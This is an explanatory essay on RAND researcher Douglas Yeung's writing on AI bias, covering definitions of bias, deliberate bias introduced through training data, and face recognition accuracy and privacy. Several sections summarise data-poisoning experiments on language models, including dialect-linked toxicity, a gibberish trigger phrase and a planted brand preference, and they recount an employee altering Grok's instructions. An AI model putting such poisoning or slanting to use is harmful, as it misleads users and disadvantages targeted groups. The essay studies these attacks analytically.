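# Douglas Yeung on bias in AI and how people use AI systems

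## Who Douglas Yeung is and what he means by bias

Douglas Yeung is a behavioral and social scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit that researches public policy. He studies how people behave around technology. Since at least 2018 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about artificial intelligence (AI) that treats some groups of people worse than others, and about how the people who build, buy and use these systems contribute to the problem.

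In March 2024, Yeung was a senior behavioral scientist at RAND and taught at its graduate school, according to the note under RAND's *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI* (2024), an opinion article he wrote for the San Francisco Chronicle with Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND policy researcher. The school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School, is now the RAND School of Public Policy. In *Public Policy Graduate Programs*, the school says it was founded in 1970 and is the only graduate program in the country at a policy research organization.

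Yeung is a social psychologist. Biometric Update's *Protecting privacy, preventing bias in facial recognition essential, RAND study says* lists his specialties as communication styles, behavior and mental health when people use technology. Beyond AI, he has written for Scientific American about wearable fitness devices, and Rankless' *Douglas Yeung*, an automated index of publications, lists his papers in journals of public health, emotion and internet medicine. His work on AI also focuses on people. In the 2024 article, he and Boudreaux describe a survey of 2,800 American adults. Their main finding was that respondents cared more about what the government used a technology for than about which technology it used.

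### RAND, its sponsors and the question of whose view it is

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. Its name is short for "research and development". Most of its money comes from sponsors, which RAND lists as US federal, state and local agencies, allied governments, international organizations, universities, foundations and private companies. RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centers, independent bodies that do studies for the US government. One of them, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, works under contract to the Department of Homeland Security, whose staff guard the borders and screen airline passengers. Yeung's work on face recognition and on software for law enforcement came out of that center.

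So the department has paid, directly or indirectly, for research on tools it uses. Its Science and Technology Directorate sponsored RAND's *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2024), the full report of the survey. RAND paid for *Face Recognition Technologies* (2020), by Yeung, Balebako and colleagues, with funds its homeland security division had generated from its operations. Biometric Update counts this as indirect funding by the department. RAND peer-reviews its research reports and states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its sponsors.

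Those safeguards protect the findings more than the choice of question, since RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics. The 2020 study was meant to help the department buy and oversee face recognition better, so its premise was that the department would keep buying it. If the study leaves out whether the department should buy face recognition at all, that omission tells a reader very little about what Yeung thinks.

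Co-authorship makes it even harder to tell which views are Yeung's. Four people signed the 2020 report: Yeung and three colleagues, who were an information scientist, a specialist in AI governance and a technical analyst. Any of them could have drafted a given sentence, and the others only had to find it acceptable. The summary of the survey, Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues (2024), *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten authors followed by "et al." It is good evidence of how respondents answered, but not of what Yeung thinks the government should do. The opinion article is better evidence of his views because he and Boudreaux argue in it, under their own names, that a deliberately slow rollout of new technology can be an advantage, which is a judgment that doesn't follow from survey results alone.

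The clearest evidence of Yeung's own view is *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an October 2018 article in Scientific American about people who might put bias into AI on purpose. He was its only author, and the magazine attached a note that it reflects the author's views. *Identifying Systemic Bias in the Acquisition of Machine Learning Decision Aids* (2021), a paper on how police and border agencies acquire software, is safer to read as a team's work. A library catalog lists Yeung as its only author, but the abstract credits the paper's central framework to "researchers" at the homeland security center.

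### How a system learns, and two ways it can be wrong

In machine learning, a programmer supplies a large set of examples and a procedure, and the computer works out a rule that it can apply to new cases, as *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* explains. In conventional software, the programmer writes the rule directly. The examples are called training data, and each one usually includes the answer that someone has decided is right, such as whether two photos show the same person or whether a borrower repaid a loan. The program makes a guess, compares it with the answer, adjusts its internal numbers to bring the next guess closer, and repeats this many times. The result is a summary of patterns in the examples, including ones nobody wanted.

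Osonde Osoba, an engineer who was then Yeung's colleague, gives a simple example in RAND's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018). A hospital trains software to pick the best nurses from a set of applications, using profiles of its excellent past nurses, most of whom were women. The software will then tend to rate women as the better fit, even though no one programmed it to consider sex. Gaps in training data can also do harm. Yeung gives the example of face recognition that does badly on women and people with darker skin because engineers developed it mainly with photos of white men.

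A system that sorts people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it wrongly flags or matches, such as an innocent traveler whose face it matches to a wanted person. A false negative is a case it should have flagged or matched but missed, such as a wanted person it fails to recognize. Making a system stricter about what counts as a match generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so a low figure for one means little without the figure for the other.

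An invented example shows how the errors can fall unevenly. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 innocent people in each of two groups. It wrongly flags 1% of the first group and 5% of the second:

- first group: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 innocent people flagged
- second group: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 innocent people flagged

Across both groups, the tool flags 60 of 2,000 innocent people, or 3%. A vendor who reported only that average would be telling the truth, but the buyer wouldn't learn that innocent people in the second group are five times as likely to be flagged.

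The gap also changes how much an officer can rely on a flag. If each group also includes 10 real offenders and the tool catches all of them, 20 people in the first group are flagged and half of them are offenders. In the second group, 60 people are flagged and only one in six is an offender. The alert looks the same for both groups, so an officer who trusts every flag equally will be wrong far more often about the second.

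### Three senses of one word

Yeung's publications use "bias" in at least three senses. He and his co-authors wrote for different readers and did not organize these senses into a system, but what would count as a remedy depends on which sense is meant.

Yeung and colleagues define undesirable bias as a system's inaccurate representation of a group whose members share some trait, such as a demographic one. To test for it, one compares what the system reports about a group with the truth about that group. The tool with the 1% and 5% error rates fails this test.

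In Scientific American, Yeung instead starts with algorithms that unintentionally cause "disproportionate harm to entire swaths of society". Identifying bias in this sense requires looking at how the algorithms affect people. His two examples are software that wrongly predicts that black defendants will commit future crimes and face recognition that works poorly for women and people with darker skin. In both, inaccuracy causes the harm, so both senses of bias apply and a reader can easily mistake them for one.

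The same article later describes bias as "a systemic challenge" and a flaw in the structure of society's infrastructure. The 2021 paper makes this third sense more specific by dividing the purchase of a tool into five steps, from planning to maintenance. Bias can enter the tool during development and deployment, but decisions at the other three steps affect whether that happens and how badly. On this view, an engineer could inspect every line of the finished software and still miss part of the fault, because that part lies in what the agency asked for and how it chose the tool.

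A second invented case shows how the three differ. A city has 10,000 innocent residents in each of two groups. Its police buy a camera system that wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people it scans in each group. A commander puts the cameras where residents have reported the most crime. Over a month, the cameras scan 1,000 innocent people from the first group and 5,000 from the second, and the system wrongly flags 10 people from the first group and 50 from the second.

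Those are the same totals as before, but without the inaccuracy. The software is unbiased by the 2020 definition, since it is equally accurate for both groups, but something is badly wrong by the 2018 definition, since a resident of the second group is five times as likely to be falsely accused. The cause is systemic, because the gap requires both the software's errors and the uneven placement of its cameras. Flawless software would accuse no innocent person on the same streets, and the existing software would accuse equal numbers from each group if its cameras were spread evenly. The vendor and the commander can each truthfully report that their own part passed its test. Retraining the system on more varied faces, the usual remedy for inaccuracy, would not change these totals.

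The reverse can happen too. Suppose a clerk checks every flag from the tool with the 5% error rate against the person's documents before anyone acts. If the clerk catches every mistake, the software still misrepresents the second group, but the harm shrinks to some lost time at a counter. That is a big assumption, and Yeung and colleagues list human interpretation of results among their warning signs because the person who checks can bring in bias as well as remove it.

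### NIST's categories, and bias that does no harm

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, categorizes bias differently. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) divide it into systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. Statistical bias distorts results consistently in one direction, unlike random error, which evens out over many cases. Human bias comes from the people who design, run or rely on a system. The NIST team argues that most efforts to reduce bias concentrate on data sets and algorithms and overlook systemic and human bias.

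These categories sort bias by its source, so they do not exactly match Yeung's senses. Inaccurate representation is close to statistical bias. Disproportionate harm has no category of its own, because Schwartz and colleagues treat harm as a result to which all three kinds contribute. NIST uses "systemic" to cover society's institutions at large, while the 2021 paper applies it to the steps of a government purchase. Yeung treats human bias as a cause. He wants developers to identify and address their own biases, and the 2020 report warns about the people who read the results. Under NIST's categories, the camera case would involve little statistical bias and a good deal of systemic and human bias, so the two accounts agree on the main practical point, that testing the software is not enough.

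They differ on whether bias is always bad. Schwartz and colleagues write that some bias is purposeful and beneficial, as when a shopping site models its customers' preferences to show them things they will like. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, go further and argue that AI cannot work without a certain kind of bias. Autocorrect, for example, has to favor "the" over "teh". They call this positive-tendency bias and distinguish it from statistical bias, meaning error in the model or its data, and from discriminatory bias, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups.

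They illustrate the point with two identical dice, both weighted to land on six. A gambler uses one in secret to cheat the other players. A class builds the other, with their teacher's knowledge, for a contest in which sixes earn everyone a better grade. Emory and Grossman distinguish the two cases by their purpose, openness and fit with legitimate goals.

This argument is more persuasive for dice than for police cameras. The commander in the invented city has a lawful purpose and may have announced every camera, but the second group still bears five times the risk. Emory and Grossman are aware of this problem, as they point out that US courts recognize "disparate impact", in which a rule that looks neutral has discriminatory effects. But they also hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. The camera system has the same error rate for everyone, so either that claim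 is too strong or "statistical" must be defined broadly enough to include a commander's decision about where to put a camera.

Their distinction matters for Yeung's 2018 statement that "Any bias is a concern." The claim is plainly false if bias includes autocorrect's preference for correct spelling. It is much easier to defend for the kind of bias his article discusses, a systematic error or disadvantage that affects one group of people more than another. The 2020 report uses the more careful phrase "undesirable bias", which allows for harmless bias. Because the report has four authors, it is unclear whether Yeung chose the adjective.

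## Bias introduced on purpose

In *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, published in Scientific American in October 2018, Yeung warned that "nefarious actors" might deliberately introduce bias into an AI system by hiding it in the data from which the system learns. He argued that people debating unfair algorithms usually discussed bias as an accident and were missing this possibility.

Yeung points out that AI systems learn their rules from data, much of which is already biased. An attacker therefore needs to create little new bias, and can instead share a data set they know is skewed or keep training on it. The finished system will look like another product of careless engineering, so the attacker can plausibly deny intent. Yeung concludes that intent would be hard to prove and attacks therefore hard to deter.

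Two lenders could train software on the same old loan records, from years when branch managers turned away good applicants from one ethnic group. One lender never checks the result. The other runs a test, learns that the software will reject that group twice as often, and uses it anyway because it doesn't want those customers. The data, code and rejections are identical, so nobody could tell from studying the software which lender was malicious and which was negligent. The only evidence is the test report in the second lender's files.

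The example also suggests a limit to the argument, because a company that knows about a bias in advance tends to leave test results and emails that a court can order it to hand over. An outsider who tampers with someone else's data can deny intent more easily, because the victim's files hold no record of the outsider's motive.

Yeung writes that motivation "may be beside the point" because any bias is a structural flaw in systems society relies on. Governments, companies and individuals use data in so many ways that bias can enter whether or not anyone intends it, so he asks for remedies that cover the whole problem.

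### Four kinds of attacker

Yeung's best-supported example is a firm using an algorithm to hide discrimination in lending or hiring. He cites a US government study on big data and privacy, which found that biased algorithms could make such practices easier to mask. The study lends some support to the possibility, but Yeung names no firm that had done it.

A later hiring case is similar to what he described, though cruder. In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup for allegedly programming its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency alleged that more than 200 applicants were rejected as a result. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the software rejected one applicant immediately. She reapplied about a day later, changing only her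 birth date to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle.

The company allegedly discriminated against a group on purpose, but probably not through bias hidden in data. The law firm Akin Gump points out that it is unclear what AI tools, if any, the company used. An age limit written into software is also easy to detect, since a single applicant could expose it by changing the birth date on an application. A system that had learned to mark down something associated with age, such as an old graduation year, would be harder to catch.

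Yeung also suggests that a corporation could release biased data as bait, hoping that competitors would ruin their products by training on it. He cites nothing for this, and it is the least convincing of his cases. The data would have to do damage yet look good enough for a rival to use, and the rival would have to skip its own testing. Firms have easier options, such as rigging their search rankings to favor their own products. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of reported AI incidents, that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of this.

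Yeung also speculates that hate groups and political organizations might use biased algorithms to exclude people by race, gender or religion, or to help draw voting districts that entrench segregation. Later events support him, at least about who would attack and whom they would target. Antisemitic groups labeled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then put those pictures at the top of the results for that phrase. According to Hoffmann, right-wing trolls on TikTok reported posts by minority creators en masse to trigger automatic removal. In both cases, the attackers learned how a working system responded and gave it the input they needed, so they didn't have to tamper with training data.

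Yeung argues that foreign states might put bias into AI systems. He cites reports of social media posts and advertisements designed to inflame racial tensions, and warnings from senior US intelligence officials that attackers might secretly alter data. Both make his scenario more plausible, but neither is an example of a state biasing an AI system.

Researchers have since found something similar, though possibly with no attacker involved. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that governments shape chatbots' answers by controlling the media from which the chatbots learn. In one open collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. When Waight and colleagues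 trained an open model on 6,400 additional state-coordinated documents, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than before. The problem may be worse in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning, but they say it need not be intentional and believe that so far it hasn't been. Propaganda that a government puts on the web for its own citizens could be identical to propaganda written to sway chatbots, which is the deniability Yeung described. The measured bias favors governments, but it is not evidence that the models treat any ethnic or religious group worse.

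Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database that Hoffmann studied took place in experiments and did no real-world harm. This is only a weak reason to doubt that deliberate attacks are common, because in borderline cases she assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. A successful attack of the kind Yeung describes would therefore probably be counted as an accident.

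### Poisoning experiments since 2018

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a system learns something its builders did not intend. Yeung acknowledged that the idea was not new. Researchers now treat attacks on fairness as their own category, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes them from attacks on a model's performance or robustness.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested bias against a group directly in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*. They further trained two small versions of Meta's Llama model, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training data mixed ordinary questions and answers with a few examples that paired African American Vernacular English with racist stereotypes. They then gave the models the same prompts in that dialect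 and in standard American English, and used an automatic detector to score the answers for toxicity, with higher scores being worse.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | 1B model: dialect / standard | 3B model: dialect / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 5.30 / 0.80 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.84 / 11.5 | 35.07 / 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 16.58 / 0.35 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.40 | 2.43 / 1.82 |

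With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000, both models became far more toxic toward the dialect. Abbas and colleagues conclude that standard English stays largely unaffected and that larger models are more vulnerable. Their results only partly support these conclusions. In the smaller model, the score for standard English rose about 38-fold, nearly the same factor as for the dialect. With 15,000 ordinary examples, the larger model did worse after 50 poisoned examples than after 200. After 200, it scored better than the model that had seen none.

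I would not read a precise effect size into results this erratic.

The experiment shows that an attacker who can reach the training data can use a few hundred examples to create a gap between dialects in models much smaller than the leading chatbots. Toxicity scores also miss some of the harm. GPT-4o, a larger model the team used as a judge, found stereotypes even in answers the detector rated as mild.

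Deniability also requires that the tool otherwise seem to work. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) poisoned simpler prediction software to disadvantage people by gender, testing four types of model on three standard data sets. When they used as many poisoned examples as real ones, the largest amount they tested, the gap between men and women reached its maximum in four of the twelve combinations. But accuracy fell by at least 18 percentage points in eleven of the twelve, a drop that any routine check should catch.

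Other experiments tested tampering in general and did not measure harm to a group of people. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. They succeeded with 250 poisoned documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used text in the style of web comments to make models favor one brand over another. The preference rose by 19 points in their largest model, but later training to follow instructions cut the effect to 2.6 points.

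### Grok and the altered instructions

The clearest public case of deliberately slanted output occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said an employee had changed Grok's instructions, which are separate from its training data, to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ...* (2025). South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution and that claims of genocide are unfounded, according to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*.

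This was deliberate bias on a racial subject, but it is not evidence that Grok served users of one race worse than another. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and expressed antisemitic views while programmers under Musk's direction were working to remove "woke ideology" from its replies, PolitiFact reported. That output was hostile to Jews, but it is much less clear whether anyone intended it.

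### Would remedies for accidents stop an attacker?

Yeung lists three remedies that others had proposed for accidental bias: a more diverse workforce, more diverse training data, and transparency about how algorithms reach their results. He expects work on developers' biases and on data to also help against people who would exploit AI.

A diverse workforce would do little to stop an outsider from introducing bias on purpose, and a firm that wants to discriminate controls whom it hires. The best argument for diversity here is that varied staff may notice harm that others overlook. For instance, a team that includes speakers of African American Vernacular English would be more likely to test a chatbot in it. This helps detect harm, provided that managers want to hear about it.

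Broader data has a similar weakness. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, as Souly and colleagues found for their trigger phrase, adding clean text won't dilute the attack. The dialect experiment is inconclusive. With 200 poisoned examples, raising the number of ordinary examples from about 4,000 to 15,000 sharply reduced the larger model's toxicity toward the dialect but nearly tripled the smaller one's. Collecting from more sources can also give attackers more places to plant poisoned text. Still, broader data would make it harder for a lender to justify using skewed records by claiming it has no others, and it could plausibly help where state media makes up much of the available text.

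Transparency is the most promising of the three because it makes deliberate bias harder to deny. Kachwala reported that after the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and let the public comment on every change. Publishing them would expose another edit of that kind, but not bias learned from data. Graf and colleagues warn that developers who reveal their data sources and filters also give attackers information about how to get past them, although how much this helps is unknown. They suggest checking where text comes from and being more suspicious of pages that accept anonymous posts. Yeung's list includes no such security measures.

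Yeung wants society to keep examining the outcomes algorithms produce, which is a better answer to deliberate attacks than the three remedies. The iTutorGroup applicant did this when she changed her birth date, and she didn't need the company's code or proof of its motives.

### Whether motive is beside the point

A good security argument supports Yeung's view that any bias is a structural flaw. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker can exploit demographic biases already present in a finished model, without access to its training data. Since this includes accidental biases, a developer has reason to remove a bias before knowing how it got there.

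Motive is harder to set aside in law. The legal news site JD Supra notes that the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of intentional discrimination and that the parties settled before the court made any major ruling on the technology. What a company knew matters even when no group is singled out. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth kept using a tool to deny care although the company knew that 90% of the denials were wrong.

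The complaint alleges that the tool had a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The company denies wrongdoing and says the tool served only as a clinical guide. If a court found that the company knew about the errors, they would look much worse than a defect nobody had noticed.

A defender of Yeung could answer that the law should rely less on intent. If a lender were liable for unjustified unequal results whatever its motive, it could not defend itself by calling them an accident, and plausible deniability would be much less useful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the iTutorGroup settlement bars the company from asking for a birth date before making a job offer and requires it to adopt anti-discrimination policies and training if it hires in the US again. Those measures would suit accidental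 bias just as well, which supports the argument for relying less on intent. But this approach works only for companies that courts can reach, not for a foreign state or an anonymous troll.

Motive also matters for security, because an attacker can try again. A developer who finds an accidental gap in the data can fill it and test the result, but one who finds sabotage also has to ask what else the attacker changed and how they got in. Yeung's argument allows for this. He says only that motivation "may be" beside the point, and a developer can still repair the bias first and investigate afterward. xAI corrected Grok's instructions by reversing the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that someone had circumvented the company's review process, which xAI had to learn before it could promise checks to stop employees from doing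 it again.

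## Face recognition: consent, accuracy and privacy

Face recognition systems can treat groups unequally even when nobody has sabotaged them. *Face Recognition Technologies*, a May 2020 report, examines which ordinary uses of the technology are most likely to produce errors or intrude on people's privacy. Yeung wrote it with Rebecca Balebako, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria and Michael Chaykowsky, with the Department of Homeland Security in mind. Biometric Update quotes their two central questions: how society can benefit from face recognition while protecting privacy, and which methods can reduce the unequal harm its errors cause.

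They define privacy as a person's ability to control information about themselves. By this definition, a traveler filmed by a hidden camera loses some privacy even if nobody misuses the footage.

The team reviewed existing research and used it to build a simple scheme for sorting face recognition systems. They then studied particular cases in more depth to find warning signs. They describe the project as exploratory and not a comprehensive introduction to privacy, bias or face recognition. They did not examine existing systems or review their accuracy rates, which they left to future work, so their accuracy rankings are general judgments rather than measurements.

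### How a match is made

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with one or more stored templates, as the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* explains. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system reports a match if the score reaches the match threshold, a cutoff that the operator or vendor chooses.

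Raising the threshold makes the system stricter. Developers use different scales for their scores, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that a score is not the probability of a match. A buyer can easily misjudge what a threshold means. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

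The number of comparisons matters as much as the threshold. Verification compares one face with one stored image to check a claimed identity. Identification compares one or more faces with many stored images to find out who someone is, and each extra comparison is another chance of a false match. In an invented example, software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons of different people:

- verification: 1 comparison, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match
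- a search of 1,000,000 stored faces: 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = about 10 false matches
- the same search at ten times the error rate: about 100 false matches

Scanning a crowd requires even more comparisons. If an airport checks 50,000 travelers a day against a list of 1,000 wanted people, the software makes 50 million comparisons and about 500 false matches. Officials could raise the threshold until the false match rate fell to one in 100 million, or about one every two days, but they would then miss more of the wanted people.

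These calculations assume that the software treats each comparison separately and that every pair of faces is equally easy to confuse. But NIST notes that some search software doesn't treat comparisons separately, and that false matches are much rarer between people from different regions than within a group. It therefore estimates the number of false positives by multiplying each group's share of the people searched, the false match rate for each pair of groups, and each group's share of the stored set.

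NIST gives a hypothetical example in which software searches a set of 20,000 women's faces and 80,000 men's. The software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons between women and one per 10 million between men. A search for a woman who isn't in the set then produces 0.2 false matches on average, 25 times the 0.008 for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the stored faces.

### Sorting uses by consent and comparison

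Yeung and colleagues ask whether the person consents to a proposed system, and whether the system compares one image with one image or some images with many. They use the answers to estimate how accurate the system will be and how much it threatens privacy.

| | One-to-one | Some-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| **With consent** | Passport check: most accurate, low privacy risk | Visa screening: medium accuracy, low privacy risk |
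| **Without consent** | Detainee identification: medium accuracy, high privacy risk | Airport crowd surveillance: least accurate, high privacy risk |

The team explicitly describes the passport check as one-to-one verification with consent. The positions of visa screening and detainee identification in this table are inferred from the accuracy and privacy risk the team assigned to each.

Real systems don't always fit a single category. The US border agency's Traveler Verification Service compares a live photo with a gallery of stored photos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. This is a one-to-many comparison, though travelers experience it as a passport check. It was already common when the RAND report came out. *Facial Recognition* (2020), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that by May 2020 the agency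 and its airline partners had put face recognition in 27 airports to confirm departing travelers' identities.

Detainee identification can also change category. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, an older study of police face recognition, describes officers comparing a new mugshot with a whole database of mugshots. That would put a person in custody in the same category as someone walking through an airport, although the mugshot is a far better photo.

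The scheme also treats every size of "many" the same. At the invented rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, about one in 330 searches of 300 passengers' photos would produce a false match. A search of a million photos would almost always produce several.

Consent is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. The software does better with a clear, well-lit picture of someone facing the camera, which people who consent usually provide, but police can also get one from a detainee who has no choice. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system in one NIST test searched 1.6 million mugshots, missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches and made a false identification about once in 300. When the leading mugshot system instead compared kiosk photos with visa photos, its rate of misses rose about 18-fold, to roughly one in 30. A buyer who relied on consent alone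 would probably have expected it to do better on the kiosk and visa photos than on the mugshots.

The scheme is still a quick way to see that crowd surveillance deserves more scrutiny than a passport check. The project was exploratory and was meant to do no more than that. But an agency choosing between two products would also need to know the image quality, the number of stored faces and the threshold.

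### Does accuracy cost privacy?

Yeung and colleagues list as a key finding that "every system requires a trade-off between accuracy and privacy", but their rankings seem to contradict it. They rank passport checks best on both measures and crowd surveillance worst on both, so an agency that switched from crowd surveillance to passport checks would gain both accuracy and privacy.

The two findings are compatible if the trade-off applies within a single system and the rankings compare different systems. An agency that already runs airport cameras could make them more accurate by collecting sharper and more recent photos of the people on its list, or by keeping full-face images so staff can check matches. Either change would give the government more information about people. A developer whose software does badly on one group has a similar problem, because the usual fix is to collect more photos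 of that group.

Even on this reading, "every" is too strong. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the error rate in NIST's verification tests fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. An agency that installed newer software could have made fewer mistakes without photographing anyone again, although the developer may have needed more faces to train it. Deleting stored photos that an agency doesn't need protects privacy and leaves fewer faces to match wrongly.

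So an agency should decide how it will use the system before tuning it. If a one-to-one check is enough, the agency can avoid much of the trade-off that comes with a large search.

### Whether consent at a border is free

The Federation of American Scientists reports that US citizens entering the country may opt in to face recognition, and that the government deletes their photos after 12 hours. Non-citizens have to take part, and the government keeps their photos for 75 years. The results can be equally accurate for both groups, but only the citizens have consented. Under Yeung and colleagues' definition of privacy, the check on non-citizens belongs in the high-risk row.

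Visa screening raises the same doubt. Applicants can refuse to supply a photo only by giving up the trip, so they consent only in a weak sense. They do at least know about the photo, unlike people filmed in a crowd, and a scheme can reasonably distinguish the two cases. But "low privacy risk" describes the citizen's position much better than the applicant's.

Citizens can choose more freely if refusing causes them little trouble. According to The Washington Times (2025), a federal privacy oversight board found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, uses face recognition on a voluntary basis. But a traveler who is late for a flight may still do whatever the officer seems to expect.

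A person can also consent to one use and be subjected to another. Beth Williams, a member of the oversight board, told the TSA to study whether it could add terrorist watchlist data to its system. If it did, travelers who had agreed to an identity check would also be part of a search for suspects. There may be good security reasons for that search, but the original consent doesn't cover it.

### Red flags and recommendations

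Unexpected or secondary use of personal information in a complex system is one of five red flags that Yeung and colleagues identified from their case studies. The other four are:

- capturing someone's image without consent
- giving people no accessible way to correct a wrong match
- using poor training data, which can perpetuate human bias
- having people interpret the results, since they can introduce bias and may need the system to store more full-face images or video

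The team makes three main recommendations. Agencies that gather facial data in public should protect it, reduce how much is available by anonymizing it or by other means, and set strict rules against unauthorized access. They should check whether the size or makeup of the data sets could skew the results. They should also design "blacklists" (the lists of people a system looks for) to avoid bias, and find thresholds with acceptable rates of false positives.

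"Acceptable" doesn't specify whose error rate counts. A system usually applies one threshold to everyone because it can't adjust to the person in the photo. A threshold that works well on average may be far too loose for one group. NIST advises buyers to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This stricter standard will make the system miss more true matches in every group.

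A blacklist can be unfair even if the threshold for a match is fair. If police put many members of one group on the list, innocent members of that group are more likely to be wrongly matched, because more of the listed faces resemble theirs. The team was right to make the design of the list a separate task.

### Error rates by group since 2020

Five months before the RAND report appeared, NIST found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. The best software has become much more accurate since then, but large gaps remain.

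The Federation of American Scientists summarizes NIST's verification results from March 2025. Averaged over the ten best-performing systems, the false positive rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. False negative rates varied much less.

The gap between the extremes is even wider. The top system falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 in about one in 50. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region, so roughly one in 50 West African women over 65 could pass as any given woman in that group, which makes the system a weak identity check for them.

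NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives occur even between excellent portraits, and that too few training photos of a group can contribute to them. Poor lighting and badly aimed cameras mostly cause false negatives. This distinction supports Yeung and colleagues' advice to examine training data, but more varied data may not be enough. The Federation cites experiments in which balanced data sets still produced unequal results.

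The size of the gaps is uncertain. Estimates for small groups are noisy, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier still. NIST also uses country of birth in place of ethnicity. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation that the racial difference in practice is about 1.5 times, although a vendor has an obvious interest in the lower figure. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, from June 2026, says that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups.

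NIST says that some algorithms perform similarly across demographic groups, but that leading ones generally still make more errors for some groups than for others. Buyers therefore need results for the product and version on offer, because a claim that face recognition is or is not biased is too broad to help them.

Who a false positive harms depends on how the system is used. At a passport desk, most people are who they claim to be, so a false positive mainly helps an impostor. In a crowd, almost nobody is on the watchlist, and the people the system wrongly matches are bystanders. The same difference in false positive rates between groups can therefore be a security weakness at the passport desk and a civil rights problem in the crowd. Yeung and colleagues' scheme ranks the two uses by overall accuracy, which hides this distinction.

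The department's own tests show why the type of error matters. A TSA identity-checking system had success rates above 99% across demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. This is good evidence that the system rarely turns away honest travelers of any group, but it provides little information about how often an impostor would get through.

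### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, Biometric Update described Robert Dillon, a white man from Florida, as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a face match. The difference probably comes more from counting methods than from a sudden surge in cases. Neither count can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have gone unnoticed. Face recognition led to 2,878 arrests by New York police alone in their first five years of using it.

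Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. It took him two years to clear his name, an example of the red flag about redress. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not.

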